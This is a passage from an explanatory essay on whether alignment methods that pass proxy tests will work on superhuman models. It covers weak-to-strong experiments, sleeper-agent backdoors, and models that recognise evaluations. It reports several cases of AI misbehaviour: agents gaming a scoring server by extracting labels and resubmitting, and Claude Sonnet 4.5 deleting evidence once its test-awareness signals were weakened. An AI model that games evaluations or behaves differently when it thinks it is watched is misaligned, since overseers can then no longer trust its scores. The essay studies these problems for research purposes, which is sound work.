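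She could have avoided this mistake without a larger model by running a *positive control*, which tests a method in conditions where it ought to succeed. If the method still fails, the test can't show how it copes with worse conditions. Burns and colleagues ran such a control by also giving the students five examples with correct labels, and the small students still did badly. Their main problem was therefore that they couldn't learn much from five examples of any quality, rather than the teacher's mistakes, which the experiment was meant to study. A positive control would have shown her that her models were too small to test prompting, though not whether it would work in a larger model.

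The success in large models may also be misleading if, as Burns and colleagues suspect, pretraining leakage makes prompting look better than it is. The same experiment could then wrongly eliminate a method when the student is small and wrongly pass it when the student is large.

The confidence loss shows a milder version of the pattern, since it helped large students but not small ones. Researchers have good practical reasons to test on small models. Wen and colleagues chose their pair of models partly because each training run takes less than two hours, which lets AI agents try many ideas. But testing on small models will tend to filter out methods that need a capable model, and the target problem involves very capable models.

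Testing at several model sizes helps because it shows the trend, not just the score at one size. A method that is behind but catching up as models grow deserves another look. A flat trend is harder to interpret. Few-shot prompting performed poorly at most of the sizes tested and then improved sharply, so even a careful plot of the small models' scores would have been little help in predicting the improvement.

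### A method that failed in one role and helped in another

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) is a way of finding out what a model knows without asking it and without any correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced it. Researchers turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and record the model's activations for each. They adjust the two sets of activations to remove the obvious difference between "yes" and "no" statements. Then they train a small classifier, or *probe*, to turn activations into a probability that the statement is true. If p₊ is the probability for the "yes" statement and p₋ for the "no" statement, training makes this quantity small:

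(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 50% every time. Training uses no correct labels. The method did about as well as asking the model directly, and sometimes worked after training on a single pair of statements. These results suggested that truth is easy to find in a model's activations.

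*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) disputed the reasoning behind CCS. Many properties besides truth are consistent in the required way. For example, a probe could call "yes" true whenever the question has an even number of words, and "no" true otherwise. For every question, one probability would be 1 and the other 0, so both loss terms would be zero and the probe would get a perfect training score without any information about the answers. A real probe can find only what the model represents, but the 2023 experiments showed that CCS and similar methods pick up prominent features that aren't knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the unstated assumption in CCS that, once researchers remove the difference between "yes" and "no", the next most prominent difference is truth.

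The measure failed as much as the method did, because the training score rewarded consistency, which doesn't identify knowledge. It would have been reasonable to give up on CCS as a stand-alone way to discover what a model knows.

In 2026, though, one of Anthropic's AI agents used CCS as one part of a method that reached a PGR of 0.93 in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment. CCS can sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true, so the method chose the labelling that agreed more often with the weak teacher. It then gave more weight in training to examples on which CCS and the teacher agreed, and very little to the rest. After a first round of training, it searched for small changes to the model that made its answers confident and kept them the same when the two options were swapped. Finally, it combined the results of 16 runs.

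The weak labels supply some of what CCS lacked. If the probe had tracked something like the number of words in the question, it would have agreed with the teacher only about half the time, and the weights would have been close to random. That would have wasted data without systematically teaching the student anything false. The labels offer less protection if the probe predicts the teacher's labels, because it would then also agree with the teacher's mistakes and make the student more likely to learn them.

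The 0.93 is a score for the whole combination, so it doesn't show how much the probe contributed. The probe probably contributed something, because the agents usually tested their methods by removing parts. The 2023 criticism is still correct, but it ruled out one use of CCS. A researcher who had read it as ruling out CCS itself would have discarded a useful component.

### Removing planted behaviour

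For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained model organisms to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared and normally the rest of the time. They then tested standard safety training on these models, and it failed to reliably remove the bad behaviour. The implications for safety training depend on whether planted flaws are harder or easier to remove than flaws that arise naturally.

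Those who think planted behaviours are harder to remove than natural flaws point out that the researchers deliberately trained the behaviour in and tied it to a trigger. Training can correct only what a model does during training, so it may never correct a behaviour that stays hidden until the trigger appears. A natural flaw would have to develop while ordinary training was already discouraging bad answers. Developers also use safety training partly to prevent bad tendencies, and a method can do that well even if it can't remove one that already exists.

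The opposing argument is that a planted flaw may be shallow. Researchers add it with a fairly short stretch of training at the end, whereas a tendency that developed throughout training might be hard to separate from the model's abilities. A capable model with its own aims might also deliberately behave well during safety training. On this view, safety training failed the easy version of the problem, and developers should expect it to do worse on the real one. Settling the dispute would require applying the same safety training to planted flaws and to similar flaws that arose on their own.

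If a developer argues that a model must be safe because it has been through safety training and now behaves well, a single counterexample refutes the argument, even if its flaw was planted deliberately. The claim that safety training usually helps is harder to refute this way, because it matters whether the planted flaw is typical.

### When to stop and when to come back

In the earlier example of 100 candidate methods, working methods passed the proxy 95% of the time, and a method that failed had about a 0.4% chance of working. The cases above suggest that 95% may be far too high for some proxies. If working methods pass only half the time and the others still pass 30% of the time, discarding every method that fails removes, on average, 2.5 of the 5 working methods and 66.5 of the 95 others. A method that fails still has about a 3.6% chance of working (2.5/69), which is not much less than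 the 5% it started with.

It still makes sense to begin with the methods that passed. At ten weeks for a thorough investigation, researchers would spend about 124 weeks for each working method they found among the passes, and about 276 among the fails. With the original 95% figure, they would spend nearly 2,700 weeks for each one among the fails. So with a good filter it is sensible to throw the failures away, and with a poor one it is better to put them at the back of the queue. (These pass rates are invented too.)

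If a second team tests the same methods and its results are independent of the first team's, a method that fails both times has about a 2.6% chance of working. But if both teams use models that are too small, the second failure may add no evidence. A different kind of test is usually more informative than a repeat.

The best reason to stop working on a method is an explanation of its failure that also applies to the target. The learning algorithms in *AI Safety Gridworlds* had no mechanism for pursuing anything except the visible reward, and a harder environment would not have given them one. Another strong reason is that the method failed with more help than it could ever have on the target, such as correct labels or a judge who knows the answer. Researchers should first check that their implementation succeeds on some easier problem and that the method also fails on a different measure.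 They should then drop the particular use they tested, as the critics of CCS could fairly have done with unsupervised knowledge discovery.

If the cause of a failure is unknown, or may go away with time, the failure should only lower the method's priority. It helps if researchers record what they suspect and what would change their minds. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the lack of rebuttals had held debate back, so they added rebuttals and found no improvement. That result is more useful than an untested explanation. When Wen and colleagues tried another of their agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 and saw no clear gain, they suspected that the problem was how they had drawn out the model's preferences, and they named alternatives they hadn't tried.

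Some of these checks take little effort. Before running a debate experiment, a team can measure whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. If it isn't, a null result will be weak evidence about debate with a better critic. A team that attributes a failure to small models can repeat the test whenever a larger one comes out. If the method still fails with models as large as the team had earlier estimated it would need, the team should stop attributing the failure to model size.

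## How much does passing a proxy test show?

A method that passes a proxy test gets more money, more staff and perhaps a place in a company's training process, while one that fails can be given lower priority. It therefore matters how much a pass shows. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, its researchers took methods with high scores on one proxy and tried them on other proxies, then tried one on a much larger model.

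### What became of a score of 0.97

Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both openly available. The student had to judge either which of two chat answers people preferred or whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem was right. For each subject, the researchers tested the student on examples like those in training and on less familiar ones. The less familiar mathematics questions came from a competition, and the less familiar coding questions were harder than those in training.

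The agents developed their methods on the chat data. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back the PGR. Each agent began with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, and they shared their findings and code. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days (800 hours in total across the agents), at a cost of about $18,000. This means that, on this dataset, training on labels from a model an eighth of the student's size worked almost as well as training on correct labels.

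The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, retuning the settings but not changing the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, twice the best human-tuned result. Another top method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. That method relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

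The agents also cheated. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which model seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were mostly correct. Some agents trained with many random seeds and built on whichever result scored best. Others extracted labels from the server by changing one test answer at a time and resubmitting. If the score went up, the new answer was right. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions would have helped only if the limit were around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

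Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it caught. The mathematics result is good evidence that the 0.97 did not come mainly from undetected cheating, since labels stolen from the chat test would not help with mathematics. A test on less familiar examples within one subject gives much weaker protection. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the less familiar questions, presumably because those questions had the same shortcuts.

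The last trial was on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. According to Anthropic's news page, the researchers tried the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues' technical post identifies a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. This method prompts the strong model in several ways to choose the better of two answers and measures how strongly it leans toward each. It uses those leanings to estimate where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, corrects the labels and trains the student on them. It then repeats the correction twice, using the partly trained student to help. On Sonnet 4, the best version gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

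Wen and colleagues suspect a flaw in how they elicited the model's preferences. They only asked it to answer A or B immediately, without letting it reason first or scoring each answer in a richer way, and the preferences they measured were too weak to correct many labels. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they started with, and that a method carries over to a new setting only if those features are present there too.

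One trial like this can't settle much. Suppose someone had given the method a 50% chance of working at this scale, and had expected a working method to show a clear gain in half of first attempts and a useless one to appear to do so in 5%. After this result, they should lower the 50% to about 34%, which is far from ruling the method out. The trial is also weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97, because nobody tried that one on Sonnet 4. It does show that a method can score a PGR of 0.78 and still fail at the first attempt on a larger model, in a setting where researchers could still check the answers. Sonnet 4 is itself only a proxy for the target problem, though a more realistic one.

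### The best of many candidates

The methods could be expected to do somewhat worse outside the chat data, because the researchers chose which ones to carry forward by their scores. A method's score on a proxy depends partly on strengths that would carry over to other tasks and partly on the proxy's quirks, such as a lucky set of test questions or a trick that suits these two models. The highest-scoring method has usually benefited from both, so its score tends to overstate how well it will do elsewhere.

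If the two parts are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), and the quirks average out to zero, then

expected quality = average + r × (score − average)

Here "quality" is the part that carries over, "average" is the mean score of all the methods, and r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If the average is 0.4 and quality and quirks each have a standard deviation of 0.1, r is one half. The best scorer of 100 methods then has an expected score of about 0.75 and an expected quality of about 0.58. For the best scorer of 10,000, these rise to about 0.94 and 0.67. Testing more methods finds better ones in this example, but the top score rises twice as fast as the quality of the method that earned it.

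Testing the winning method on new questions of the same type corrects for any luck it had with the original ones. But a method that relies on a trick specific to that type of question, or to the models tested, would keep its advantage. The drop from chat to code is therefore more informative than another round of chat questions would have been.

Agents can deliberately make selection worse. Chen and colleagues, whose agents tried to fix ten alignment failures in small models, monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. One common trick was to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers chose among the leading methods using a benchmark the agents had never seen. That meant the benchmark was no longer a fully independent test of the winner, so they used the longer conversations described earlier, which had not influenced the choice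 of any method.

Selection can also happen in ways that don't look like a search, such as trying several training lengths and reporting the best. Burns and colleagues tested much the same thing when they used the correct labels to stop training before the student began to copy its teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 compared with using the weak labels to choose when to stop. They point out that this is cheating and not a valid method, since nobody would have the correct labels on the target problem.

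### Checking finished models and training against the check

How much selection weakens a pass as evidence depends on how the search uses the test. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott illustrated this with a test for misalignment. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but a random idea from the list has a 90% chance of producing a misaligned one. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. For any misaligned model that fails, a tiny adjustment would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

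Suppose first that the developer uses the test only after training, throws away any model that fails and starts again with another idea. In 100 attempts there will be about 10 aligned models, of which 9 pass, and 90 misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. Half the models that pass are aligned, so passing raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. The developer will need five or six attempts, on average, to get a pass.

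Now suppose the developer penalizes models during training for failing the test. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is the tiny adjustment. Nearly all the models will then pass, but still only about 10% of them will be aligned, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. MacDermott notes that this second result isn't mathematically certain, because nobody can be sure how a penalty would change training. The 50%, however, follows from the numbers.

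He compares the two policies to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a phrase, and the first one who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the phrase and the address where he is handing out the money. The first person to walk past looks up the translation and collects the money.

One commenter objected that the ideas on a real list won't succeed or fail independently. Many will work if alignment turns out to be easy, and hardly any if it turns out to be hard. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work and an even chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps going until something passes will get a pass in either case. The model that passes has a 69% chance of being aligned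 if 20% of the ideas work and no chance if none do, so the overall chance is about 35%. A model that passes after 20 failures has only about a 3% chance, because so many failures suggest that none of the ideas work. A developer who announces a pass should therefore say how many attempts came before it.

MacDermott accepts that the results would be bleak if aligned models were very rare or the test much worse. If 1% of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a final check raises the chance of getting an aligned model to just 2%. He also accepts that real researchers look at earlier scores and try something similar to whatever did well, rather than picking their next idea at random. This approach falls between the two policies, though he thinks it is usually closer to the final check.

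The Anthropic agents' use of test data covered most of that range. When they chose ideas based on earlier scores, they were using the chat test as a validation set, which is how Wen and colleagues describe it. When they extracted labels from the server, they were close to training on the test. The mathematics and coding data had no part in the search except in retuning settings, so they came closest to MacDermott's final check, and the scores on them deserve more trust than the 0.97.

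### A proxy can rank methods in the wrong order

Selection effects make the top-scoring methods look better than they are, but this may not matter to researchers who only want to know which method is best. If a proxy overstates every method's performance equally, the top-scoring method is still the right one to develop further. If it overstates some more than others, researchers may choose the wrong method.

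Burns and colleagues conjecture that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works especially well on a task the model predicts is likely to appear in ordinary text. If they are right, their setup could rank the two methods in the wrong order. Suppose prompting has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.70 and fine-tuning has 0.60, and that leakage accounts for 0.25 of prompting's PGR and 0.05 of fine-tuning's. On a task with no leakage, fine-tuning would win by 0.55 to 0.45. Both methods might have passed the original test, but researchers would have put most of their effort into prompting, the worse method without leakage. Nobody knows how much leakage actually contributes to each result, and Burns and colleagues left the conjecture for future work to test.

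Their data on when to stop training include a measured effect of this kind. When the student was much larger than the teacher, using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose the stopping point raised PGR by about 15 percentage points for naive fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. A researcher who used the correct labels would therefore underestimate the confidence loss's advantage by about 10 points, and would choose the wrong method if its true advantage were smaller than that.

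Model size can also change how methods rank, as it did with few-shot prompting. Wen and colleagues' agents mostly failed with ideas based on reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt, probably because the models were too small to use them. Nine agents that share a leaderboard will quickly drop whatever scores badly on the models they have, so an incorrect ranking also determines which ideas they go on to improve.

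### A perfect score from a model that recognised the test

A model can also spoil a test by noticing that it is one. The best-known case is probably the Claude Sonnet 4.5 result that Nanda used to explain proxy tasks, which Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes. The main test put the model in 100 staged situations where it could do something wrong. In one, the model had been sharing a company's secrets, a compliance scan was due, and a gap in the logging would let it delete the evidence. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked in more than 80% of its responses that the situation looked like a test.

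When Anthropic's researchers weakened any of the model's internal signals for being in a test, the model mentioned tests less often. Weakening some of these signals also led it to misbehave in up to 8 or 9% of the situations. In the compliance scan example, it deleted the files. To check whether any disturbance would have this effect, the researchers disturbed ten unrelated signals by the same amount, and the model never misbehaved.

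The 8 to 9% is the highest figure from several signals, most of which gave between 0 and 5%, so selection may have inflated it too. It might instead be too low, if the model still partly recognised the tests. It is below Sonnet 4's 11%, so Sonnet 4.5 had probably improved, though by less than the fall to zero suggested. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly and sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that training had improved the model's behaviour in some ways that depended on recognising tests and in others that didn't.

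Other tests gave more reassuring results. In 50 situations where the model could sabotage research, it always said it suspected a test and never misbehaved. Weakening the signals raised the rate of misbehavior to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test involving financial crime, the model seldom mentioned being tested, and it never misbehaved with or without the change.

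None of this shows that Sonnet 4.5 was hiding bad intentions. Anthropic suggests that noticing a test might simply remind a model of its principles. The change may also have damaged its reasoning a little, since it deleted the files without the deliberation that models usually show when they misbehave in these tests. But a developer needs to know what the model will do when nothing reminds it, and the original score of zero could not tell them. (Even with a model that never recognises a test, zero out of 100 is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that misbehaved in 3% of such situations would still get through all 100 about one time in twenty.)

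The problem has persisted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested that the results would be unreliable. Anthropic found that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more than its predecessors did and could apparently tell most tests from real use, although so far this had only modestly affected its behaviour.

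Recognising a test doesn't always change how a model behaves. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models favour their own survival, then suppressed test awareness in two of them. The bias did not increase in either model, though it should have if they had been hiding it. The researchers couldn't suppress test awareness in Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed signs of it 42.6% of the time and had a low bias score of 12.7%. They therefore don't know whether that score reflects the model's real tendencies or good behaviour for the test.

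### Drug screens and heart patients

Researchers in some other fields can compare a proxy score with the target itself, because the target is something they can eventually measure, such as a patient's survival.

Drug companies test large numbers of molecules on cells, proteins and animals before they try a few on people. They have become far better at this. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) offer an explanation based on *predictive validity*, the correlation between how candidates rank on a test and how they would rank on the outcome that matters. In their mathematical model, raising this correlation by 0.1 often helps more than testing ten times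 as many candidates.

Their simplest model has one test, with scores and outcomes that follow a joint normal distribution. If 1% of all candidates are good enough to succeed, the model gives these chances that a candidate selected by the test is one of them:

| Correlation between test and outcome | Keeping the top 1 in 1,000 | Keeping the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
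| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

If a company starts with a correlation of 0.5 and selects the top 1 in 1,000 molecules, it could get from 23% to 35% either by screening ten times as many molecules or by improving the correlation to 0.6. If it starts with a correlation of 0.3, improving the test helps more than the extra screening. Scannell and Bosley point out that most people in the industry would regard a tenfold increase in screening as a great advance, but would hardly notice a change of 0.1 in a correlation they probably don't know. They also find that when a test is very poor, even a huge amount of extra screening achieves almost nothing.

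AI agents do for alignment research roughly what automated screening did for drug discovery. They let people try far more methods, but they do not by themselves make PGR correlate better with success on the target, and nobody knows how strong that correlation is. Drug discovery has a similar problem. Companies mostly judge a test by whether the molecules it selects pass the next test, but two tests can agree well with each other while both poorly predict what happens in patients.

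Scannell and Bosley also suggest that good tests tend to become unnecessary, because a disease with a reliable laboratory model soon has good treatments and researchers move on to diseases with worse models. This is only a hypothesis, but something similar could happen in alignment. Developers may fix the failures that have good proxies and be left with those that have poor ones, even though no proxy has become worse.

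A low correlation between a proxy and its target mostly wastes money, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), treatments that had passed a proxy test turned out to be worse than no treatment. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry record, describes a pilot study of 500 patients in the early 1980s that looked for drugs able to suppress the beats safely over a year. The pilot was too small to show any effect on deaths, but its results were encouraging enough to justify a full trial, which began in 1987 and randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo.

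The doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and admitted to the main trial only those who responded. So the drugs had passed the proxy test in everyone who took part. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Deaths from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as likely on the drugs as on placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial in 1989 and the part testing a third drug, moricizine, in 1991, both because of excess deaths.

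The extra beats were a sign of danger, and the drugs did suppress them, but the proxy didn't measure the drugs' other effects. Flecainide slows the electrical signal through heart muscle, and in muscle short of blood this can let the signal circle back and set off a fatal rhythm. An alignment method could pass a proxy test in the same way if it removed a visible sign of a problem but had a harmful effect that the test didn't measure.

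People can take even this lesson too far. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accept the trial's findings but argue that doctors have applied them to many patients unlike the ones it studied. Nearly four in five of the trial's patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. Newer studies suggest that the drug may be reasonably safe for some people with stable heart disease. Most of these studies were not randomised, though, and Karakasis and colleagues don't think they justify a change in practice. If the drug is reasonably safe for these people, doctors have wrongly ruled it out for them for more than thirty years because of a trial that measured the right outcome in a different group of patients.

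### Good lessons according to experts, and according to test results

The most recent comparison of a proxy with its target uses AI models. Schools want to know which lessons help children learn, but measuring that takes about a year, so they often ask trained observers to rate the teaching instead. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) gave 16 language models transcripts of US fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons and asked them to rate seven aspects of the teaching. Experts had rated the same lessons from video. The dataset also included an estimate of how much more or less each teacher's pupils had learned that year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

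Hardy and Kim measured agreement with a statistic called Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of lessons and asks whether two sets of ratings put them in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. They calculated τ twice for each model, once against the experts and once against the pupils' learning.

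Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with the learning gains, and often agreed less. Some smaller or older models were slightly better at picking out the lessons where children learned more, apparently because they failed to follow the rating instructions and reacted to superficial features of the transcript that happened to correlate with learning. A developer who chose a model by its agreement with experts, as most would, could easily have ended up with one of the worst at picking out those lessons.

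The learning estimates are noisy, and they describe a teacher's whole year, while each model was given only part of a single lesson. This noise would pull all the figures for learning towards zero and make a real relationship hard to see. It is less likely to make a positive relationship look negative, though with a limited set of lessons this could happen by chance for some figures. The study also covers only one subject and two school years in one country, and the experts had watched the lessons while the models could only read them. It shows that a model can get better at matching expert ratings without getting better at recognising the lessons from which children learn, but it doesn't show that the ratings are useless.

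Hardy and Kim also tried combining the models' ratings, a common remedy for unreliable individual judges. In one approach they gave more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge, and in another they counted only the cases in which all the models in a group agreed. Both approaches often made the ratings match learning less well. The models' ratings resembled one another much more than they resembled the experts', which suggests that the models applied similar criteria for how good teaching looks in writing. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so requiring them to agree did not remove those mistakes.

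## Can several passed tests add up to justified confidence?

The value of passing more than one test depends on whether the tests go wrong in the same places. Hardy and Kim's language models tended to make the same mistakes about lessons, so their agreement proved little. Agreement between two proxy tests that share a weakness can prove just as little.

### What a second pass adds

In the earlier example, 5 of 100 candidate methods would work on the target. Working methods pass the proxy 95% of the time and the others pass 30% of the time, so a method that passes has about a 14% chance of working. Suppose researchers then test the 33 or so survivors on a second proxy with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first proxy's, about 4.5 working methods and 8.6 others pass both, and the chance rises to about 35%. If the second proxy repeats the first one's errors exactly,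 every survivor passes again and the chance stays at 14%. Most real pairs of tests probably fall in between. For example, if the second proxy repeats the first one's result for half of the methods and its results for the rest are independent, a method that passes both has about a 20% chance of working.

With fully independent proxies, seven passes would be enough for the company that wants to be 99% sure before it deploys, though about 30% of the working methods would fail at least one. But suppose that 10 of the 95 unsound methods fail only with superhuman models, and do as well as working methods on any test that researchers can run today. The other 85 still pass each test 30% of the time.

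| Independent proxies passed | Chance of working if today's tests can expose every unsound method | Chance of working if 10 of the 95 fail only with superhuman models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 12% |
| 2 | 35% | 21% |
| 3 | 63% | 28% |
| 5 | 94% | 33% |
| 7 | 99.4% | 33% |

More tests eventually remove nearly all of the 85, but they can't separate the 10 methods that don't work from the 5 that do. Even if working methods always pass, the chance that a passing method works can't exceed 5 in 15, however many present-day proxies are used. To raise that chance further, researchers need information about the 15 that today's scores don't provide.

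### Why ten papers can be worth only two

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that people who assess a new AI agent could easily overcount their evidence. They imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each with some evidence that the agent's successor is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing its own objective. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the *persona selection model*, a theory that training mainly selects which character a language model plays. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading, even if each experiment was sound.

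Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the successor has a 20% chance of scheming before anyone reads the papers. If the theory is right, a paper comes out favourably 90% of the time when the successor isn't scheming and 30% of the time when it is, so each favourable paper divides the odds of scheming by 3. Ten independent favourable papers would reduce the chance to about 1 in 236,000. Now suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case papers come out favourably 90% of the time whether or not the successor is scheming. Ten favourable papers then divide the odds by only 10, which leaves a 2.4% chance of scheming. Two independent favourable papers would reduce the chance almost as much, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it further.

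Papers can share errors because the agents that wrote them have the same weights and training data, because the human reviewers have the same biases, or because the research relies on the same methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others may appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

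It is not obvious how to correct for this. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Debate and similar methods don't yet help much either, because they typically break a claim into parts that combine by simple logic, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing *Bayesian belief networks*, which safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These networks can help with known dependencies, but not with an assumption that nobody has noticed.

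### Drawing tests at random

Developers can make independence more likely by drawing their tests at random from a large collection. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) calculate how many tests developers would need. They represent what people want from a model as a population of specific requirements, each with its own situations, error measure and error limit. A self-driving car might have to drive much as people do on ordinary roads and also avoid collisions in rare hazards. Because each requirement has its own error limit, driving very well on ordinary roads can't make up for collisions.

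The developer tests a finished model on randomly drawn requirements and accepts it only if it passes all of them. Let ε be the largest share of requirements that the model may violate by more than a margin γ, and let δ be the acceptable risk of approving a model that violates more. The developer then needs

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements, and

k = ln 2 / (2γ²) examples of each.

For ε = 1%, δ = 5% and γ = 0.1 (with errors on a scale from 0 to 1), this comes to 600 requirements with 35 examples each. If the model violates a requirement by more than the margin, 35 examples have at least a 50% chance of revealing the violation. So if it violates more than 1% of requirements that badly, each draw has at least a 0.5% chance of revealing a violation, and the chance that all 600 draws miss is less than 5%.

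Passes can therefore add up to a guarantee, but only for the population from which the developer drew the tests. No population of tests that people can run today includes a failure that appears only in superhuman models, so even 6,000 passes would not protect against it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a population that represents what people want. Thousands of near-duplicate tests could miss something important, and an AI system that writes the requirements might share blind spots with the model being tested. The guarantee also assumes that the developer finalized the model before testing. Anyone who uses the results to choose or adjust a model needs new tests or an analysis that accounts for the selection.

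### When success on a proxy carries over

Bowkis and colleagues also set out what must be true for training on an easier task to prepare an agent for a harder one. In the honesty example from earlier, predicting the results of existing tests is the *training proxy*, and designing experiments that reveal dishonesty is the *true task*, which developers can't score reliably. Their case for training on the proxy rests on three claims:

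1. Doing well on the training proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task.
2. This link still holds when the agent moves from training to deployment.
3. The agent's performance also holds up in deployment.

One of these claims can hold while another fails. After deployment, the agent might keep predicting the results of honesty tests perfectly while newer models learn to recognise those tests and behave well in them. Its predictions would be as accurate as before, but they would no longer be strong evidence about the models' honesty.

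Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to deployment than about the link between the proxy and the true task, because developers can keep training the agent on what it encounters in use. This should keep its proxy score high, but developers won't know whether the proxy still tracks the true task. To check, they have to either score the true task or understand generalization well enough to predict the result. Research on alignment methods has the same problem, and results may not carry over even when the setting changes only slightly. One method with a PGR of 0.78 brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

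Burns, Izmailov and colleagues reached a similar view of their own weak-to-strong experiments. A benchmark score measures how well a method worked under the benchmark's conditions, but people will depend on these methods under different conditions, where a failure could be catastrophic. Burns and colleagues therefore ask for experiments that resemble the target more closely. To test whether the remaining differences from the target matter, researchers could have eight-year-olds supervise today's strongest models and check whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors. They could also train a model to maximise the scores of a reward model that reached a high PGR, because a reward model that judges ordinary answers well can still give high scores to bad answers that this kind of training finds.

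Burns and colleagues also want signs of success that researchers can measure without knowing the correct answers. For example, a model that has learned the intended task should give consistent answers to differently worded versions of the same question. Researchers could still check this on a superhuman model, although work on contrast-consistent search showed that consistent answers can be unrelated to the truth.

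Finally, Burns and colleagues want to know when and why a method works. In one experiment, they trained a simple classifier on correct labels to read answers from the strong model's activations, and it was right 72% of the time. When they first fine-tuned the strong model on a weak teacher's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, which helps to explain how a student can outperform its teacher. Burns and colleagues still couldn't explain why naive fine-tuning worked so much better on language tasks than on reward modelling.

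An explanation of why the 15 surviving methods work can help rule out unsound ones in a way that another score can't. Suppose it shows that 8 of the 10 unsound methods work only because today's students are bad at imitating their teachers. Researchers could drop those 8, raising the chance that a remaining method is sound from 5 in 15 to 5 in 7. This is still far from 99%, and the explanation would come from experiments on today's models, so it could be wrong about later ones.

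### Matching claims to evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose standards for how much an experiment can justify. They are concerned with research on model misbehaviour that people describe in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, and they think much of it claims more than its evidence supports. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

| Level | What researchers have established | What it can justify |
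|---|---|---|
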